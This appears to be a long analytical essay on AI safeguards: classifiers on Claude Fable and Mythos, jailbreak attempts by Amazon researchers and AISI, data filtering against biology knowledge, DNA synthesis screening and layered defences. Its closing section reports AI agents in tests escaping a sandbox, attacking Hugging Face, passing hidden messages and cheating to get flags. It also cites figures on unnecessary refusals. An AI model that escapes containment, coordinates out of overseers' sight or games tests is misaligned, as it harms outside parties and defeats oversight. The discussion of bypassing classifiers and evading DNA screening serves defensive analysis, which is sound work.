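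The spies who posed as security testers show why a model should not simply trust a user who claims to be one. Anyone can type that claim, so it should barely raise or lower the model's estimate that the request is legitimate. Training a model to believe the claim would help impostors as well as defenders, while training it to be suspicious would hinder both.

Newer models seem to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming tasks about as often as other recent Claude models while still helping with dual-use security work. Training can therefore reduce the kind of overreaction the students met, but it cannot supply facts that the model never receives.

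Classifiers can cause the same problem. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a risky topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of tasks in a broad set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

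In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the safeguards interrupt about 5% of ordinary use. He argues that this is acceptable because the realistic alternative was not releasing Fable, which would have left everyone using Opus all the time. For most customers, this argument is persuasive if Anthropic would otherwise have withheld the model. It is less persuasive for security teams, whose work is interrupted much more often than average.

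A developer can adjust a classifier separately from the model. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*), and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this reduced blocks by about 85%. But moving a refusal from the weights to a classifier does not help Hugging Face's investigators unless the provider also knows who they are. Anthropic now offers verified organisations access with fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but a company that waits until it has been breached may not have time to apply.

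## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with and without safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had new safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity classifiers, only to approved organisations that defend important software. The two have the same weights, so any difference in what they will do for a user must come from a deployment-level measure.

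Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is therefore a good way to test how classifiers change what people can get from a model. The comparison is less useful for measuring how much harm classifiers prevent, because the two models also have different users. If Mythos customers commit few crimes, that may be because Anthropic chose them carefully.

### What the two versions share

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports nearly identical results for the two versions' trained refusals. Anthropic sent each version harmful requests in seven languages. Mythos gave harmless answers to 97.09% of them and Fable to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Each version refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

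Training also seems to have helped with requests that look harmless individually. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign separately, presenting each as a technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what its earlier answers already amounted to when combined. This behavior is in the weights, so both versions have it.

Trained refusals do much less to stop the model from finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic wants Mythos to do for defenders. In a test based on an old version of Firefox, the model with its safeguards off wrote working code to exploit a flaw in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model Anthropic offered to the public, did so in 8.8%.

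Fable's classifiers restrict public access to this ability. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Whether the exchange is blocked depends on both results. If the exchange is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead in most of Anthropic's products. In another exploit-writing test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

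| Protection | In the weights? | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse clearly harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | No | Yes | No |
| Approval of each customer | No | No | Yes |
| 30-day storage of conversations, to detect misuse | No | Yes | Yes |

This arrangement lets Anthropic serve the public and the defenders with one model. If it had trained the model to refuse all such work, it would have needed a second model for Mythos customers. But anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

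An attacker with only a Fable account has to get past the classifiers. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. Anthropic also supported a public competition in which people made about 100,000 attempts against a similar set of safeguards. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all of the forbidden tasks. This result probably overstates how well the classifiers work, because the competitors could not automate their attacks as fully as a real attacker might.

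The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of malicious work, though they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Anthropic had claimed only that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

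### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order prohibited all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable or Mythos, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

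The government's letter cited national security but did not describe the danger, and most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

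Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic added that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

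Anthropic also explained why bypassing its classifiers need not be dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable than for earlier models. A jailbreak may get requests within this margin past the classifiers without unlocking the requests they exist to stop. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had bypassed only the margin.

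On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that this bypass gave attackers very little. But officials had reason to worry when they heard of it three days after the release, because they could not know that it would stay narrow. The classifiers were the main barrier between the public and the model's hacking abilities, and AISI's testers had needed only about two days to extend a jailbreak from single questions to multi-step work.

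That is a reason to investigate quickly, and perhaps to pause Fable. It is a weaker reason to withdraw Mythos, because Mythos customers already had permission to use the abilities in question and had no cybersecurity classifiers to bypass. The restriction to foreign nationals had little to do with the bypass, because an American criminal could have used it just as easily.

The government let Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, return before Fable, apparently because officials trusted the people who would be using Mythos. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos for a limited group of American organisations that, GovConWire reports, operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use that model again the next day.

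### What Anthropic repaired

| Level | Change | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Anthropic shut off both models | The same day |
| Access rules | The government approved Mythos for some American organisations | 14 days |
| Classifiers | Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported bypass | 18 days at most |
| Weights | Anthropic announced no change | |

The new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The 18 days include Anthropic's discussions with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time.

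Anthropic had already made quick changes outside the model's weights. Two days after the release, it replaced another of Fable's safeguards, on developing competing AI models. Before the release, Anthropic's reviewers had noticed that the model gave people specific instructions for taking illegal drugs when it judged that they would take them anyway. Anthropic added a line to Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the model's answers improved significantly. Anthropic planned to address some other weaknesses of this kind when training future models.

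Retraining takes longer partly because it can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault. If Anthropic had changed the weights in response to the Amazon report, it would have had to repeat many of the tests in the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz notes is 319 pages long. A new classifier leaves the model unchanged and can affect only which requests reach it and which of its answers reach users.

The new classifier made Fable worse for ordinary programmers, because it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In return, it blocks something every other model in Anthropic's comparison could do. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier probably did more to restore officials' confidence than to protect anyone's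 computers. The change may still have been worth the extra false alarms for customers, who would otherwise have waited longer to get Fable back.

To avoid a similar dispute, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what users can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first two measures. A shared scale would have given both sides more precise terms for their dispute in June, though governments may not want to rely on one that AI companies wrote for themselves.

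### A simulated company network

A classifier failure matters more when the model is stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, tested with their cybersecurity safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the other run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

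AISI's previous networks contained weaknesses that its staff had planted for the models to find. This one, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the accompanying paper, says the network had also been through a security design review. Models had improved quickly since the summer. When AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model completed a small, weakly defended network in six of ten attempts. At that point, no model had completed a similar network with some basic defences added.

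The conditions favoured the attacker in other ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. An alert security team might notice an intruder and cut off its access within five hours, so the test doesn't show how much such a team would prevent.

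The result indicates what someone could do with a stolen copy of the weights, a universal jailbreak or an account free of the usual restrictions. It doesn't show that a customer with an ordinary OpenAI account could do the same, since the public versions have safeguards. Without those safeguards, the remaining obstacles are the target's own defences, and a well-designed network without people watching it was not enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

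### When another model will do

Fable's classifiers prevent less harm when the people they stop have better alternatives. As with OxyContin and heroin, the share of blocked harm that they prevent is 1 − d × s, where d is displacement and s is the harm done with the substitute relative to the original.

Anthropic's tests give a rough estimate of s for someone who ends up using a model as capable as Opus 4.8. That model could be Opus 4.8 itself, which is also from Anthropic, though it has its own safeguards. The table assumes the worst case, in which everyone switches (d = 1), and uses success in a test as a proxy for harm.

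| Task | Success without Fable's classifiers | Success with Opus 4.8 | s | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0.10 | 90% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 0.93 | 7% |

Real attackers can try repeatedly, which would narrow the difference in the first row. Still, the two rows differ enough to suggest that classifiers are worth their drawbacks when they block an ability that other available models lack. They can prevent a lot of harm in that case, even if nobody gives up, but very little when they block something any good model can do. The Amazon demonstration is an example of the second case, which is the best support for Anthropic's objection.

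The alternatives also differ in how well their developers protect them. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI found that the cost to an attacker of defeating the safeguards on four models from leading developers varied more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). Fable's safeguards were among the two strongest. Strengthening them further would do little to stop an attacker who can get equally useful help from one of the least protected models.

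A company may therefore prevent more harm by helping a competitor catch up than by making the next improvement to its own safeguards. FAR.AI considers catching up feasible because other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, and it has proposed a minimum standard on that basis. A company can publish its methods and share what it learns about new jailbreaks, but it cannot make a competitor spend money on defences.

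The leading developer's own safeguards still matter most while its model can do something no other model can, but this period can be short. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. Less than six months later, AISI reported that two OpenAI models could break into a much harder network. Even open-weight models trail the leading closed ones in cybersecurity by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

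There are signs that attackers have found alternatives. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It does not say how many of the attackers had first tried a well-protected model. Cheaper tools would also attract people who had never tried one, so the rise can't be used to estimate how many attackers switched from well-protected models.

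### Who gets the unrestricted version

The practice of approving customers one by one is spreading. OpenAI has offered vetted experts a modified model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In September, Anthropic released its next model in the same two forms, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for them.

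Organisations Anthropic already knew gained the most from Mythos 5. Members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, could switch to the new model on the first day, at less than half the price of the previous one. Anthropic planned to add more cybersecurity organisations gradually and to give a few biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers.

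Money, expertise and contacts help an organisation get approval, and approval gives it a further advantage over organisations without those resources, a pattern similar to the one Link and Phelan described. A small clinic is much less likely than a large bank to have someone who can apply. Nationality made the inequality worse in June, when American organisations got Mythos back while Anthropic was still negotiating for its foreign partners.

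However, other organisations can also benefit, because many of the approved ones maintain software that everyone else uses. If a Glasswing member finds and repairs a flaw in a common program, the repair also protects the clinic, even if the clinic doesn't know that Mythos exists. The repair resembles the change to Britain's gas supply in this respect, except that the clinic has to install the update. But such repairs don't give an unapproved defender the help it needs with its own network.

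Ordinary customers bear some of the burden, beyond having their work interrupted. Business customers have to let Anthropic store their conversations for 30 days, even when they use Fable through another company's platform. Anthropic wants the records to find attacks that spread over many requests, and says it will not train models on them. Nationality rules would add another burden for companies that employ foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such companies might need controls on any internal tool that passes requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee could reach the model through it.

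Approval also makes an account more valuable to steal. A thief who takes over a Mythos account avoids the cybersecurity classifiers that apply to ordinary Fable accounts. The National Cyber Security Centre describes illegal resellers, which suggests that there would be a market for such access. A developer that removes the classifiers for approved customers therefore has to watch their accounts most closely, even though it has the most reason to trust those customers.

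## Biological weapons, from training data to DNA orders

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cover biology as well as cybersecurity. But besides a model's advice, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs genetic material or a live pathogen, the laboratory skills to handle it, and a way to spread the result. Defenders can intervene at each of these points, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

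AI companies can filter training data, train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers and check accounts. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers' orders. If these measures fail, vaccines and well-prepared hospitals can limit the damage.

### How much a chatbot helps in the laboratory

Changing a model can prevent only the harm that the model contributes to. Most public studies of that contribution have people answer questions or make plans at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave novices multiple-choice questions, written questions and programming tasks. Doing well on these tasks does not show that a person can keep cells alive in a dish.

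*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the web but no language models. Nobody received a protocol, and participants were taught only about safety and how to use a chatbot.

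Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the researchers also looked at partial progress. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

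That estimate limits how much a perfect model-level measure could have achieved. If access to a model multiplies a novice's chance of success by r, then:

share of successes that depend on the model = 1 − 1/r

With r at 1.4, removing the model's help would prevent about 30% of successes. It would prevent about 62% at the top of the range and none at the bottom. The calculation leaves out anyone who would not have tried without a chatbot's encouragement, so the true share could be higher.

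It also describes models that are now more than a year old. The participants' conversations suggest why those models helped so little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but were often wrong on a task that involved choosing DNA sequences and materials. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but better text may do less to make up for a lack of hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

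### Removing biology from the training data

Training data filtering is meant to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the filtering has to be automatic and use little computation per document.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered a model's training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selected which of the rest to remove. A newspaper article about a flu outbreak, for example, might be flagged by the word search but kept by the classifier. The classifier used less than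 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They trained one on the whole collection and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter did not use the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main collection.

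Testing what a model doesn't know turned out to be difficult. On a standard public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model judged each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance outside biology.

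Dropping a whole document to remove a few sentences also loses a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, the words and parts of words a model learns from. If a page about growing vegetables has one passage on food poisoning, the model can still learn from the rest. The filter has to use context, since "virus" may refer to an illness or to a computer program.

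Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few for any dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to train a model with knowledge of biology but not of medicine. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing. One filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

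The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. Filtering by token also left the model easy to train afterwards. It learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model. A model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering slightly lowered exam results in biology, the nearest subject, and did not affect other subjects. The exam results may understate the effect on a vaccine researcher, whose daily work is much closer to what a real filter would remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep the missing knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. This would combine a model-level measure with an access rule, and it relies on a filtered model's ability to use text it is given.

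### How the knowledge can come back

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps, and the models remained substantially weaker on dangerous biology than an unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The result shows that an attack on a filtered model requires more computation, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, so it doesn't show what a determined group with more time could do.

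Rathi and Radford measured how much retraining it took to restore a model to the level of an unfiltered one. After token removal, this took 13 times as much text as after a leading method of machine unlearning. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and comparison methods, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, a developer that filtered whole documents should not count on a tenfold advantage. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, which partly offsets the good news about scale.

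It is much easier to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read, so they did well once they were given the abstract that contained each answer.

A technique called circuit breaking did better here. It trains a finished model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing, and models treated this way mostly failed the questions even when given the answer. Retraining on harmless text quickly undoes this, whereas filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same retraining. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. Adding false biology to the training data showed no convincing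 benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little because a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is convincing when the person needs a fact from an abstract, but less so when the model can combine hundreds of papers and explain them to a novice. They did not test their small models on this task.

### Why open-weight models are the strongest case

When the US government objected to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier running within 18 days. The developer of an open-weight model can't respond this way, because nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy run a classifier, verify their identity or keep a record of what they ask. Any protection has to be in the weights. A little retraining removes trained refusals, but data filtering lasts longer than any other method in these studies. Open-weight models are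 therefore the best argument for targeting the model.

The argument becomes more urgent as open models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, citing research from 2024, that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. The Decoder reported a more recent estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity. Neither figure is specific to biology, where the gap could be wider or narrower. But if the gap is similar, a dangerous ability that appears in a hosted model this winter will be present in a downloadable one by the end of next year, unless the developers of open models filter it out. After that, the hosted model's classifiers will mainly stop people who do not know how to switch to an open model.

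Filtering protects only the models whose developers use it, and an attacker can pick an unfiltered one. Developers also have to decide before pretraining, because they cannot remove documents from a finished model. If they discover a dangerous ability later, they can train a new model, keep the weights private or accept the risk. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of 2025, none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

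For a hosted model, the choice is less clear. Rathi and Radford consider even classifiers easy to defeat, although the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed days to make much progress against Fable's classifiers. Classifiers can also block harmless science, but Anthropic could retrain Fable's biology classifier to block less of it and could exempt a few approved biologists. If the company filters the training data instead, every user loses the same knowledge until it trains another model or supplies that knowledge separately. The best reason to filter a hosted model's training data anyway is that somebody might steal the weights.

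### Checking what people order

All these measures act on the model or on access to it. An attacker who uses a different model, or none, still needs biological material. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into a physical substance. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not adequately vetted the purchase. Leading suppliers later agreed on common screening standards, but for years these were voluntary.

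The usual screening software compares each DNA order with a database of known sequences. According to *Beyond sequence similarity*, it flags an order if the closest match is a sequence of concern, typically one from a dangerous organism. Suppliers may also check who the customer is, which helps because a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same sequence.

Screening that compares sequences can miss proteins redesigned by AI, because a design tool can make a protein's sequence look unfamiliar while keeping its predicted shape, and perhaps its function, the same. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). According to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, they used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of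 known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through.

The researchers worked with the companies to repair the software before publishing. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the repaired software flagged 97% of the redesigned proteins. This large improvement applied at once to orders from users of every AI model, including models whose developers had no part in the work.

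It is harder to say how dangerous the original gap was. The software missed sequences that a computer predicted would fold correctly, but those sequences might not produce working toxins. In a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, the design tools seemed unable to change a sequence enough to get past repaired software while keeping the protein functional.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then made the test harder by cutting the DNA for 5,505 redesigned proteins into pieces. Two of the four repaired tools reliably recognised the proteins from pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters). The third missed more as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of both did better.

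All four screening tools were less reliable on designs that were less similar to known proteins. Today's AI seems largely unable to produce working proteins that differ so much from known ones, but Wittmann and colleagues expect design tools to improve. They want screening software that predicts what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, and none is ready for use.

Developers of design tools might be able to help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A DNA supplier could then recognise the design and check it more carefully. This would do little about someone who used a tool that doesn't add the mark, including the open-source kind that Wittmann and colleagues used.

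### Who has to screen

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more and report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

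| Place | Status | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetic modification | Private suppliers too, if it passes |

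The American rule restrains privately funded buyers only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers, and nothing obliges suppliers to do so. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. More important, people who plan an attack are unlikely to be spending a federal grant. Many suppliers will probably find it simpler to screen everyone than to run separate systems for federally and privately funded customers, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

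Congress could close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. It and a House bill are still pending. NTI wants a combined version that covers every supplier. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could affect roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. China and India have no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers have adopted the industry's standards.

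Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy with reservations, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money for its new duties. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the wording makes it too easy to split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the DNA-printing machines that laboratories already own, since the policy covers only new ones.

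Screening is much less effective if attackers know which suppliers don't do it. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% screen and nine in ten of those would recognise a particular dangerous order. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them and never be caught. For this reason, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) also lists the target that policies and disclosures should leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

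Attackers who have to guess also risk being caught with every order. If they try three suppliers at random, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will catch them and a 63% chance that at least one will send the DNA. So screening at this level works much better if suppliers report what they catch and somebody investigates before another order arrives.

### When layers multiply

If three layers each let 10% of attackers through and their failures are independent, only one attacker in a thousand gets past all three. The general rule for two layers is:

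chance of passing both = chance of passing the first × chance that someone who passed the first also passes the second

The second term usually differs from the failure rate that a company measures when it tests a layer alone. The people who reach the second layer have already got past the first, so they may be more skilled at getting past safeguards.

Differences in attackers' skill are enough to make the layers' failures correlated, even if the layers share no technical weakness. Suppose 90% of attackers are unskilled and get past any given layer 5% of the time, while the other 10% are skilled and succeed 55% of the time.

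| Attackers | Share of all attackers | Pass any one layer | Pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 90% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Skilled | 10% | 55% | 17% |
| All together | 100% | 10% | 1.7% |

Each layer still stops 90% of attackers, but 17 in a thousand now get through instead of one, and nearly all of them are skilled. A fourth layer of the same kind would still let through about nine in a thousand. Flexible resources help against every layer, so the people who have them account for most of the remaining danger. Tests on average users will therefore make a stack of safeguards look safer than it is.

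Layers can also share a technical weakness.

| Two layers | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Refusals and a classifier on one hosted model | A jailbreak that works on both, or a switch to another model |
| Data filtering and circuit breaking | Retraining combined with supplied documents |
| Two screening programs that compare sequences | A protein unlike any known one |
| Sequence checks and customer checks | A supplier that does neither |
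| Data filtering and DNA screening | Scientific training that makes the model's help unnecessary |

The second row comes from an actual test in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering and circuit breaking worked well together because they failed against different attacks, but a single combined attack still beat both. This is the best direct evidence in these studies on whether safeguards fail independently, but it concerns two measures inside the same model. Nobody has measured how often people who get past a model's safeguards would also get past a DNA supplier.

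Those two failures may be less closely related, because an AI company runs one measure and a DNA supplier the other, the measures examine different things, and jailbreaking a model does not change the DNA being ordered. But AI may be weakening this separation. Mehta and Hopkins write that generative AI now affects nearly every step of making a biological weapon, and the *Science* study found that a design tool made the supplier's software less reliable. If the same AI system can explain the biology and help with the order, removing its safeguards weakens both measures.

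Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospitals, since DNA screening is only one tool among many and people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. A hospital's preparations can help even if a classifier fails or a supplier doesn't check its customer, and they would also be useful in a natural epidemic.

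## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to break in. Within two weeks of OpenAI announcing this, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had also attacked outsiders during their tests. Account checks are meant to stop people with harmful aims, but the people who ran these tests were trying to make AI safer.

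When an agent does unintended harm, the cause may be a badly designed test, a disposition the model acquired in training, or both. An operator can often fix a test within days, but a disposition is present in every copy of the model's weights.

### Three disclosures in two weeks

All three organisations were running similar exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice target. In most of the exercises, it also has to retrieve a hidden piece of information called a flag. The testers switch off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure everything the model can do.

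OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on 21 July. In the test, ExploitGym, agents had instructions to attempt advanced attacks inside a sandbox with no direct internet access. The sandbox was connected to an internal service for installing software, and the agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how the agents also used the service to leave each other messages, although they had separate tasks and no approved way to communicate. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

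Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents had already found the right flag by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they found it. But they had read that the published version does check this.

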